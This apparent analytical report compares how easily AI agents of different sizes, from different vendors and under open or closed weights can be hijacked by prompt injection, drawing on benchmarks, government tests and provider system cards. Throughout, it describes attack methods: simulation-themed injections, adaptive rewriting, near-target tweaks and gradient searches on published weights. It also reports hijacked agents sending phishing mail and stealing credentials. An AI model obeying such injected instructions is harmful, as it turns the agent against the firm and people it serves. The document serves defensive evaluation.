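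Larger models were not reliably more resistant to attack. Qwen3 VL has 235 billion parameters, many times more than an office graphics card can hold, yet 53% of the collected attacks worked on it, the highest share of any model, compared with 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These percentages partly reflect how the researchers built the set, since most of the attacks had originally worked on weaker models. That is less likely to explain why attacks transferred more readily from resistant models to weaker ones than the other way around. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit something basic about how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, while simpler tricks work only on models without that training.

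Choosing an obscure local model therefore gives a firm little protection. A criminal who develops an injection against a leading API model can send the same text to everyone, and it will probably work better on a less resistant model, even one the criminal has never seen. In the competition, 63 nearly identical attacks, based on telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

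### Product tiers on the Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan followed the competition with a benchmark of new scenarios, and results from 2026 show more clearly that smaller models are easier to hijack. Anthropic published figures in the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5. The benchmark uses 28 scenarios in which an injection tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaked data or an unintended payment. Its 1,130 attacks had transferred well between models. The figures below give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

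| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Sol, Terra and Luna are OpenAI's large, medium and small versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI does not publish their parameter counts, but it sells Terra and Luna as cheaper models. Attackers succeeded against Luna more than twice as often as against Sol. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was about three times as vulnerable as the higher-tier Opus 5. The difference between companies was larger. Attackers succeeded against Sol ten times as often as against Opus 5, and more than three times as often as against Sonnet 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public APIs, which may have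 included safeguards, so the method probably did not favour Anthropic.

OpenAI's own test ranked the three GPT-5.6 models in the reverse of the Gray Swan order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. GPT-Red was the attacker, and OpenAI had also used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the test partly measures how well each model learned to resist a familiar attacker. A small model may learn this as well as a large one and still do worse against unfamiliar attacks. That would explain why the two tests disagree, though neither was designed to check it. The Gray Swan order is more relevant to a firm, because its attackers will not limit themselves to attacks the developer trained against.

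OpenAI's next generation was much harder to hijack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used an enlarged set of 1,810 attacks, and Sol did worse on it than the 20.0% in Anthropic's table, so Astra's 8.5% cannot be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. OpenAI also reports substantial improvements for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna over the GPT-5.6 models they replaced. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 at release as its most robust model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark.

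Even among one developer's models, which ones are easier to hijack depends on the agent's task. The Opus 5 system card includes tests with adaptive attacks in three settings. The table gives attack success rates by number of attempts, with reasoning on and without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products.

| Setting | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% | 0.31% | 0.45% |
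| Operating a computer through its screen, 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% | 2.25% | 0.82% |
| Web browsing, 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% | 0.93% | 29.7% |

Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, yet attackers hijacked it in 71 of the 129 browsing scenarios and Sonnet 5 in only nine. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, Sonnet 5 was the easiest of the three models to hijack. The models' coding results barely differ, and Gray Swan had developed the attacker for that test against earlier models. A firm that wants an assistant to search the web would learn more from the browsing results than from any overall ranking.

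In the same tests, reasoning made agents harder to hijack in some settings but easier in another, so an operator cannot assume that turning it on will make a particular agent safer. It cut the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 from 6.04% to 2.25% when the model operated a computer. For the older Opus 4.8, it cut the rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in browsing from 17.8% to 31.5%.

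### What repeated attempts add up to

In Anthropic's card, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 38% (1 − 0.969^15), but the measured figure was 20.0%.

The simple calculation gives too high a figure because 3.1% is an average over scenarios of unequal difficulty. OpenAI says the benchmark calculates the chance of at least one success for each type of attack goal, then averages those chances. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt against Sol worked 14% of the time in 22% of scenarios and never in the rest. The average for one attempt would be 14% of 22%, or about 3.1%. Fifteen attempts would break about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, or about 20% of all scenarios. Real success rates surely vary less neatly, but any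 variation between scenarios lowers the overall figure, because extra attempts mostly go to scenarios that have already been broken or never will be.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred, so the gap widens as attempts accumulate.

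The lower measured figures are less reassuring than they look, because they average over 28 scenarios, while a firm's assistant does a few kinds of task many times. In the illustration above, a firm whose invoice handling was among the vulnerable scenarios would face a 90% chance of being hijacked by the fifteenth email, while a firm whose task was not among them would face no risk from those attacks. The simple calculation can still be about right for one injection aimed at one task, because the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the models they had originally worked against, many failed the second time. An attacker whose email fails once may therefore succeed by sending it again.

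Small differences between models on a single attempt can also mislead, because they can grow with repeated attempts. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 5.5%, which are more realistic for an inbox that receives hundreds of messages from strangers each week.

### Weak models that fail the attacker

A low attack success rate can also mean that the model was not capable enough to do what the attacker asked, which *WASP* (Evtimov et al., 2025) calls "security by incompetence". *WASP*, a benchmark of prompt injections on realistic websites, found that web agents started to follow the attacker's instructions in up to 86% of cases but often failed to complete the attacker's goal.

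A benchmark that counts only completed attacks can make a weak model look as safe as a strong one, even if the weak model follows injected instructions almost three times as often. Suppose an attack takes five steps: open the address book, find the finance director, search the inbox, copy the right message and send it. A weak model that follows the injection half the time and gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about a third of the attacks it attempts, for an overall success rate of 16%. A strong model that follows the injection only 18% of the time but gets each step right 98% of the time has the same 16% success rate.

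A small model's incompetence protects a firm only against attacks that take several steps. Replacing the account number in a draft reply, recommending a product, or leaving a clause out of a summary each takes only one. The protection also disappears when the operator upgrades to a more capable model that is no better trained to resist injections. Tests should record whether the agent started the attacker's task as well as whether it finished, so that incompetence isn't mistaken for resistance.

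How much this affects a benchmark depends on the scoring method. b3 tests a single step, so a model cannot fail halfway through a long attack, but it can still produce a malformed tool call. For the legal assistant, b3 checks whether the recipient and text of the outgoing email match what the attacker specified, so a model that follows the attacker's instructions but garbles the message gets too high a security score. The competition also limited the agent to a single turn, though that turn could include several tool calls. The same effect may have somewhat raised the security scores of the competition's weaker models, and it may partly explain why Luna came out ahead of Sol in OpenAI's test.

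### What size predicts

The most informative comparisons are between models of the same family and generation, which the developer has probably trained in much the same way. In most of these, the smaller model is somewhat easier to hijack. The difference ranges from almost nothing, for gpt-oss in b3, to roughly a factor of three, for Sonnet 5 against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. In some results the smaller model is harder to hijack, including Claude 4 in b3 and Sonnet 5 in web browsing. In the data-leak experiment by Rall and colleagues, the larger model was safer in the gpt-oss family, but the smaller one was safer in Qwen3. Smaller models are modestly easier to hijack on average, but there are too many exceptions for a firm to rely on size when choosing between two particular models.

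Developers have achieved larger changes within a single tier. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, with reasoning on, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding and from 31.5% to 3.70% in browsing. On OpenAI's indirect test, it fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI credits this drop to training against GPT-Red, though Astra is also the more capable model. TechRepublic reports that planting fake reasoning in the model's context worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against Sol. Smaller models are not always easier to hijack. In the competition, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to hijack than Nova 1 Premier, the top model of the previous generation.

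In b3, which covers models up to late 2025, newer releases were only slightly more secure on average than older ones. The big improvements came in models that developers had trained specifically to resist injections. A firm choosing a local model should therefore look for evidence of that training before it pays for a graphics card that can run a larger model. A recent 20-billion-parameter model with good results on indirect injections is a better choice than an older or untested 70-billion-parameter model.

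The smallest models call for more caution. gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B need a decent graphics card, and their results may not carry over to a 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop. The two models that reasoning made worse in b3 were both the smallest in their families. Until someone tests a particular laptop-sized model against strong indirect attacks, an operator should assume it will follow a well-written injection and restrict its tools accordingly.

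Offices that run quantised models face another uncertainty, because none of b3, the competition and the Gray Swan benchmark compares a full-precision model with a quantised copy of itself. Quantisation tends to reduce capability somewhat, and more capable models are somewhat more resistant to hijacking, so a small loss of security is plausible. A test that counts only completed attacks could miss that loss if the quantised model follows the injected instructions but fails to carry them out. A published score for the 16-bit version is therefore weak evidence about the four-bit file on the office machine, and the operator needs to run the attacks on that file.

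## Whether open-weight models are easier to hijack than closed ones

A firm that moves its assistant from an API to an office machine usually switches from a closed model to a smaller, open-weight one. Open-weight models may be easier to hijack if their developers have put less work into training them against injections. Better training could fix that weakness, but attackers could still use the published weights to study the firm's exact model in private.

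Closed weights alone don't make a model resistant to hijacking. Closed models were the easiest targets in both the web-search experiment and the public competition, and in b3 some open-weight models did better than some closed ones.

### The US government's hijacking tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has run the most prominent comparisons. In September 2025, it reported that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of three models it evaluated from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

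The evaluation compared models by country, which only partly matches a comparison of open and closed weights. The four American models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and gpt-oss, and gpt-oss is open-weight. The ratio also doesn't show the absolute risk, since "twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

A year later the evidence was more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined an open-weight model the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. The assessment used HijackEval, a private benchmark in which an agent works in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers place an injection in one of these and check whether the agent partly or fully completes the attacker's task.

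One part of HijackEval uses 31 attacks that CAISI found online. It tests 12 combinations of four attacker tasks and three places to hide the injection (an email, a calendar event or a document). For each model and combination, the testers try the attacks on practice scenarios, pick the most effective one and measure its success on separate test scenarios. Picking the best attack for each model is closer to what a real attacker would do, and using separate test scenarios keeps lucky successes in the practice scenarios from inflating the result.

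In the other part, which is adaptive, an automated system writes attacks tailored to each model and tests them one at a time, while CAISI tracks how well the best attack so far performs. CAISI repeated this search five times for each model, but with only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack, so the adaptive results cover far fewer scenarios.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. In the adaptive test, whose result is more useful to a firm, it appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

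F5 Labs rated the same model much less favourably. On its July index of resistance to common attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B scored 81.13 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08. The index combines prompt injection with jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden content out of the model, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is vulnerable to prompt injection. But the inclusion of jailbreaks can't fully explain why F5 Labs and CAISI disagree, because CAISI also found GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks. A firm considering GLM-5.2 should not rely on either result alone.

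CAISI does not appear to have published a hijacking test of any later model. In early December 2026, its news list at NIST showed two model assessments after its assessment of GLM-5.2. Both covered cyber capabilities, which reveal little about how easily an outsider can take over the model itself. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute, measured how well Kimi K3 could break into other systems. The September assessment of GLM-5.3 had the same focus, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

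### Attacks that resemble the task

*On Task, Off Track* (2026), by Gong, Wang and colleagues, provides the broadest comparison for newer models. They suspected that models learn to reject instructions that obviously abandon the user's task but still accept small changes to it. In one example, a user asks a banking agent to set up a recurring payment of 50. A conventional injection tells the agent to change the user's password, while a "near-target" injection tells it to set up the recurring payment to the same recipient, but for 51.

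Hijacks that change one detail in otherwise normal-looking work are more worrying for the staff assistant, because that is what both a payment fraudster and the counterparty in a deal want.

The NTBench benchmark takes tasks from existing datasets. A language model receives each task with a correct outcome and writes altered outcomes, along with injections meant to produce them. One set of injections is meant to cause errors, such as a wrong date, and the other harmful results, such as a private phone number in a public announcement. Every tested model faces the same attacks, with three attempts per case. Deviations that a model also makes without an injection don't count.

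The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The document tasks include answering questions, summarising text and completing code. AgentDojo is an established benchmark for agents that use tools for banking, Slack, travel and office work.

| Model | Weights | Documents: fixed attacks | Documents: errors | Documents: harm | AgentDojo: fixed attacks | AgentDojo: errors | AgentDojo: harm |
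|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Closed | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
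| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Open | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |

Most of the open and closed models perform similarly on fixed attacks, except for DeepSeek's model on documents. But Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash did better than every open-weight model on both kinds of near-target attack, in documents and on AgentDojo. They also did so on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks.

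GPT-5.6 Sol, however, performed like an open-weight model. On AgentDojo, attackers induced errors in Sol about twice as often as in Kimi K3, though they induced harmful actions in Kimi K3 somewhat more often. A firm switching to Kimi K3 would have clear reason to expect more hijackings if it had been using Opus 5, but not if it had been using Sol.

Some of Sol's weakness may come from its settings. Gong and colleagues turned reasoning off for Sol and DeepSeek but set it to low for Opus 5, Gemini, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Reasoning often makes a model harder to hijack, so DeepSeek might also have done better with it on.

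GLM-5.2 resisted all of CAISI's public attacks, but it may still have had the weakness found in its successor, GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 almost never followed the fixed attacks on documents and never did on AgentDyn, but near-target injections caused errors in 35.7% of document cases and 41.0% of AgentDyn cases.

Experts checked samples of the attacks and the scoring. They found that 87% to 98% of the altered outcomes, depending on the type, were wrong or harmful, and they agreed with the automated judge of the document tasks 91% to 93% of the time. For agents, the gap between fixed and near-target attacks is less certain, because a near-target attack often counts as successful as soon as the agent makes the wrong tool call, whereas a fixed attack has to change the simulated environment. This difference in scoring affects all seven models, so it matters less when comparing them.

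### Attacks revised against each model

NTBench uses undisguised instructions and never revises them. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an attacker gains by revising. Its program starts with disguises used in the public competition, such as text that imitates a system message or a step in fixing an error. After each attempt, it records whether the agent obeyed, partly obeyed, detected the attack or ignored it. A language model then rewrites the injection using the full history of attempts.

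Four open-weight models were attacked on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark of harmful actions and data theft. The figures are the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded.

| Model | AgentDojo: fixed attacks | AgentDojo: IterInject | InjecAgent: fixed attacks | InjecAgent: IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% | 2.0% | 44.8% |
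| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% | 3.6% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% | 3.2% | 90.3% |

The InjecAgent results show that testing with a fixed list of attacks can make models look safer than they are. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time against all four models, but revised attacks succeeded in a third to nine-tenths of cases. AgentVigil, an earlier adaptive method, did about as well against some of the models, so the weakness isn't specific to one attack program.

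Of the four models, Qwen3.5-27B is the most relevant to an office because it is small. On InjecAgent, the program needed fewer than three revisions per target on average to succeed against it. The attacker doesn't need much computing power either, since the model that rewrote the injections in the AgentDojo tests, Qwen3-8B, can run on a laptop.

Chen and colleagues didn't test any closed models, so their results can't show whether open-weight models are easier to hijack. But vulnerability differed widely among the open-weight models they tested. DeepSeek's model was the most vulnerable to IterInject on both benchmarks, and Z.ai's was the least vulnerable. DeepSeek's newer model was also the weakest against NTBench's fixed attacks on documents. A firm can learn more from the developer's record than from the licence, although near-target attacks worked well on both companies' models.

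### Comparing a bare model with a protected one

A model accessed through an API comes with its provider's safeguards, which may include classifiers that block suspicious inputs or outputs, while a local model runs with only the safeguards its operator adds. If a closed model resists hijacking better than a local one in a test, its training, the provider's safeguards, or both may be responsible.

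CAISI's comparison has this problem, according to its setup notes. It ran the hijacking tests on GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus through cloud APIs, with the same safeguards that ordinary customers get. It downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, ran them on its own servers and added no safeguards. The 2025 evaluation was similarly uneven. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that CAISI ran the weights locally, which can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have never released the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4.

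CAISI chose this setup to match how people would use each model. The results are useful to a firm deciding whether to replace an API with an unprotected local model, but they may overstate the risk for one that would add protections. For example, when Chen and colleagues put a detector in front of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, IterInject's success rate on AgentDojo fell from 47.8% to 4.1%. This nearly twelvefold reduction is about the size of the gap that CAISI reported in 2025. An attacker who also revised the injections to evade the detector would probably succeed more often.

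Safeguards probably explain only part of the difference. Many provider classifiers target requests about weapons or hacking, and may not flag an email with instructions for an assistant to forward a contract. Opus 5 achieved its strong Gray Swan result without Anthropic's extra safeguards, so training alone can evidently make a model hard to hijack.

For its capability tests, CAISI had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off. Running HijackEval on those versions would have shown how much of the closed models' lead came from the models themselves rather than from the safeguards.

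Comparisons of misuse also involve models with unequal safeguards. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts and never worked on "safeguarded Claude models". But GLM-5.3 has few safeguards, and the test measured whether users could get help with cyberattacks, not whether attackers could hijack the model.

A fair comparison would hold the following fixed.

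| What to hold fixed | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Harness, tools and permissions | A model can't misuse a tool that it doesn't have |
| User tasks and the position of the injection | Some tasks and positions are easier to exploit |
| Attacker's effort | A fixed list can favour models that trained on it, so each model needs the same number of adaptive attempts |
| Reasoning | In NTBench, it was off for two models and low for four |
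| Safeguards | Both models should run bare, and then both behind the same detector |
| Scoring | A harmful tool call and a completed theft give different rates |

The exact copy of the model also matters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at eight bits per parameter because that seemed to be the version Z.ai serves. It confirmed that this copy matched Z.ai's published results on science and mathematics, but the check did not cover resistance to hijacking. A four-bit copy on an office machine is compressed further than the one CAISI tested.

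An outside firm usually can't switch off a provider's safeguards, so it can't test a closed model without them. It can still put its own detector in front of both an open-weight model and a closed one, and compare the two setups it would actually use.

### The same model on different hosts

An open-weight model may also behave differently depending on who runs it. The host chooses the precision, the default reasoning setting and the template that marks where a tool result begins, and may add standing instructions or filters. CAISI warns that tests through an API from Z.ai, DeepSeek or another company could give different results from CAISI's own tests, especially for security.

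In Anzen Research's safety audit of Kimi K3, some of the refusal figures reflected the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. Refusing a user is different from resisting a hijacking, but a filter that blocks a dangerous request from a user may also block one planted in an email.

NTBench and IterInject both accessed most or all of their open-weight models through official APIs. This makes NTBench's comparison somewhat fairer than CAISI's, since nearly every model ran on its developer's chosen service. However, a firm running one of these open-weight models on its own server can't assume it would get the same results.

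A product's name can also obscure which model was tested. Chen and colleagues attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and fully succeeded on five of nine targets. But they ran it on MiniMax-M2.1, an open-weight model from another company, and set the agent to approve its own actions. The result is evidence about Anthropic's harness under those settings, but it doesn't measure how easily attackers can hijack Claude.

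### What published weights give an attacker

An attacker who knows or guesses which open-weight model a firm uses can download it, build a similar assistant and practise hijacking it. No provider sees the attempts, limits their number or bans the attacker. Attackers can practise on a closed model too, but they pay for each attempt and leave records with the provider.

A low success rate per email is less reassuring when attackers can test injections on their own copy of the model. Suppose one in a thousand injections works reliably against a certain model. An attacker who had to find it by emailing the firm would send hundreds of suspicious messages, and someone would probably notice, but an attacker with a copy can find it privately and send one email. For a local model, the success rate of the best attack found after a long search is therefore a better guide to the risk than the average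 over many attacks.

A copy of the model also gives attackers the feedback that adaptive attacks require. IterInject, for example, depends on a record of what the agent did after each attempt. An attacker who emails a firm normally can't see its assistant's tool calls, but can see every call made by a copy they run themselves.

An attacker who has the weights can also compute gradients, which measure how small changes in the input would change the model's output. The attacker chooses the output they want, such as a tool call that sends a file to their address, and adds some arbitrary text to the injection. They use the gradient to find replacements for each token in that text that are likely to make the chosen output more probable. They try a batch of these, keep the best and repeat hundreds of times. Gong and colleagues cite several studies that used such searches to write injections, including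 one that adapted the method to AgentDojo.

The text these attacks produce often looks like gibberish, which a filter or an employee may notice. It can also stop working when the surrounding text changes, and the attacker doesn't know the firm's standing instructions, its other emails or the numerical precision at which it runs the model. An attacker can reduce this problem by optimising the text across many plausible versions of the assistant.

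The models that suit an office are also the cheapest for an attacker to study. Gradient searches need more memory than running a model normally, but an attacker can rent enough for a 27-billion-parameter model at modest cost. The same search on Kimi K3 would require a cluster. Offices also tend to choose from a few popular families, such as Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss, so an attacker can more easily guess which model an office uses.

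CAISI notes that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. This helps criminals who want to use the model themselves, but it does not change the firm's copy, which stays as installed unless someone tampers with its files.

### What published weights give a defender

Defenders can also use the weights to inspect and change the model. Chen and colleagues examined 90 attacks on Qwen3.5-27B to learn why some succeed. They measured attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next step. In layers 31 to 47, successful injections drew much more attention than failed ones.

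To test whether this attention helped cause the hijackings, the researchers blocked attention to the injection in those layers. This changed the agent's behaviour in 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 when they blocked it in earlier layers and 3 in later ones. The result suggests a defence in which the operator reduces the model's attention to untrusted text. API customers couldn't apply it because they have no access to the layers. The defence is also far from ready for office use, because most of the successful attacks still worked despite the blocking, and an assistant has to attend to an email closely enough to answer it.

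Further training is the more developed option. Researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, used it to make Meta-SecAlign-70B from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024. They added a separate section for untrusted data to the model's prompt format. Then they took ordinary tasks and inserted an unrelated instruction into the data for each. They trained the model to prefer an answer to the user's task over an answer to the inserted instruction.

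The training method, preference optimisation, makes the model favour the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the original model did, by increasing log p(preferred | x) − log p(rejected | x) for an input x. The protection works only if the harness puts emails and web pages in the part of the input reserved for untrusted data. If the harness mixes them with the user's request, the model can't tell which text to distrust.

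In NTBench, Meta-SecAlign allowed harmful near-target actions in 5.2% of AgentDojo cases, the lowest rate of any open-weight model and slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's. That is a good result for a model built on Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024. On AgentDyn, however, its rate was 21.1%, the highest of the seven models. NTBench did not include Llama 3.3 without the extra training, so the results don't show how much the training helped.

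On document tasks, Meta-SecAlign's rate rose from 3.2% for fixed attacks to 36.7% for near-target errors. Its training examples may explain part of the increase, because a model that learns to ignore unrelated instructions may not learn to reject a small change to the task it is already doing. Gong and colleagues proposed LocalAlign, a training method that adds near-target examples to address this weakness.

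Attackers who have the weights have done considerably better against this kind of training than fixed tests would suggest. Preference optimisation resisted standard gradient searches better than earlier training methods did, but researchers then designed attacks around how these defences work inside the model, and these succeeded in a large share of cases. A firm that downloads a hardened model should expect attackers to have the same file. If the firm trains the model further and keeps the new weights private, attackers no longer have an exact copy, but some attacks developed on the public version will probably still work.

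## Replacing the provider's monitoring

A firm that switches to a local model loses the safeguards its API provider ran. This weakens the firm's security only if those safeguards protected the firm, but many of them protect other people from the provider's customers.

### Safeguards against injections and safeguards against misuse

Injection safeguards protect the customer's agent from malicious instructions in the content it reads. Anthropic uses two kinds in its own products. Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Some products also offer "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both active, an attack sent by email has to get past the probes and then the classifier.

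Misuse safeguards look for customers who want help with something harmful, such as malware or a biological weapon. They occasionally help an honest customer, for example by revealing that a thief is using the firm's API key. But they may not react to an injection that contains only instructions for ordinary office work.

Misuse safeguards can make an agent easier to hijack. When Anthropic's cyber or biology classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead, usually Opus 4.8. In a browsing test, Anthropic found that an older model answered in 16% of attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. In a coding test, attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that an older model answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The classifier may have diverted the requests with the strongest attacks, which would exaggerate the difference.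 On the Gray Swan benchmark, the fallback made no difference to how often attacks succeeded.

A firm that builds its own assistant on an API may never have had the provider's safeguards against prompt injection. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's API comes without the protections built into Claude in Chrome and Cowork, and advises buyers to get written confirmation of which published figures apply to them. If such a firm moves to a local model, it mainly loses the provider's misuse monitoring. A firm that replaces Cowork with its own assistant has much more to rebuild, because it also loses the built-in protections.

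### What a provider can see

A provider sees the text of each model call, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the results the harness sends back and the model's requests to use tools. It doesn't see whether the harness carried out a request, which hosts a tool contacted or what else the tool did besides returning its result. If a tampered calendar tool copies files to a stranger and then returns a normal list of meetings, the provider sees only the list. The provider sees more when it runs the tool itself, as with a built-in web search.

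A firm can catch some agent hijackings that no provider could, because the provider doesn't have the firm's list of suppliers' account numbers and trusted recipients.

The provider has an advantage because it serves many customers. If a criminal emails the same injection to a thousand firms, each firm sees only one odd email, but the provider may notice the pattern, though zero retention limits how far back it can look. An operator of a local model has to get warnings about such attacks elsewhere, for instance from the company that filters its mail.

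### The same model with and without safeguards

Anthropic publishes attack results for the same model with and without prompt injection safeguards. VentureBeat found no such comparison in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2 or Google's for Gemini 3, so the evidence on how much these safeguards help comes mostly from one company.

The table gives results with reasoning on, from the system cards for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. A scenario counts as broken if at least one of 200 attempts succeeded for coding and computer use, or one of 10 for browsing. The attackers differed between cards, so the rows are useful mainly for comparing the same model with and without protections.

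| Model and setting | Attempts: no safeguards | Attempts: safeguards | Scenarios: no safeguards | Scenarios: safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 9.7% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, operating a computer through its screen | 7.14% | 5.11% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Opus 4.8, web browsing | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |
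| Fable 5.1, operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Fable 5.1, web browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |

Safeguards almost eliminated hijackings in the browser but did much less for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The apparent rise for Opus 4.8, from 50.0% to 57.1%, comes from one more scenario out of 14, in which the attacker succeeded once in 200 attempts. Opus 4.6 was weak in this setting, even though the coding attacker never succeeded against it, with or without safeguards.

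The attackers' methods may explain part of the contrast. The browsing tests for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 used attacks from earlier work against Opus 4.7, with ten tries per scenario. In the screen tests, the attacker worked directly on the test scenarios and had 200 tries. The near-zero browsing results don't show what would happen if an attacker kept revising an injection until it got past the safeguards.

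The stronger coding attacker shows how much that effort can matter. Against Opus 5 without probes, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, compared with 2.68% for the previous attacker in the same setup and 0.56% in an earlier test without fallbacks. Probes reduced its success rate to 18.21%, but it still broke all 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real attacks because the attacker trained on the same scenarios, while a criminal would not know the firm's setup.

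The Fable 5.1 card also corrects some earlier results. Gray Swan had labelled runs of the Claude 5 models as having reasoning off when it was on. With the setting fixed, when Sonnet 5 operated a computer with reasoning off, attacks succeeded 4.86% of the time, not 6.04%, so reasoning helped less there than Anthropic first reported.

### Screening inputs and checking actions

The local substitute begins with an input classifier, which scans each email, document and web page before the model reads it. Meta's open-source package LlamaFirewall includes one called PromptGuard 2, a small language model trained to label text as an attack or as harmless. It classifies text without taking the user's task into account, so it is fast enough to run on everything the agent reads. But it recognises attacks mainly by their wording, so it can easily miss one written as a polite sentence saying that a supplier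 has changed banks.

LlamaFirewall's other part, AlignmentCheck, monitors the agent instead of its inputs. A larger language model reads the user's request along with the agent's reasoning and planned actions, and checks whether the agent is still doing what the user asked. If the user wanted a summary and the agent is about to forward the inbox, AlignmentCheck should raise an alarm however the injection was worded. The extra model calls slow the agent down. The checking model also reads text the attacker has influenced, so the attacker can try to mislead it too.

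With both parts running, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 17.6% to 1.75%, according to VentureBeat. That tenfold reduction is similar to what Chen and colleagues got by putting a detector in front of DeepSeek's model. The AgentDojo figures are for known attacks, and adaptive ones would probably succeed more often.

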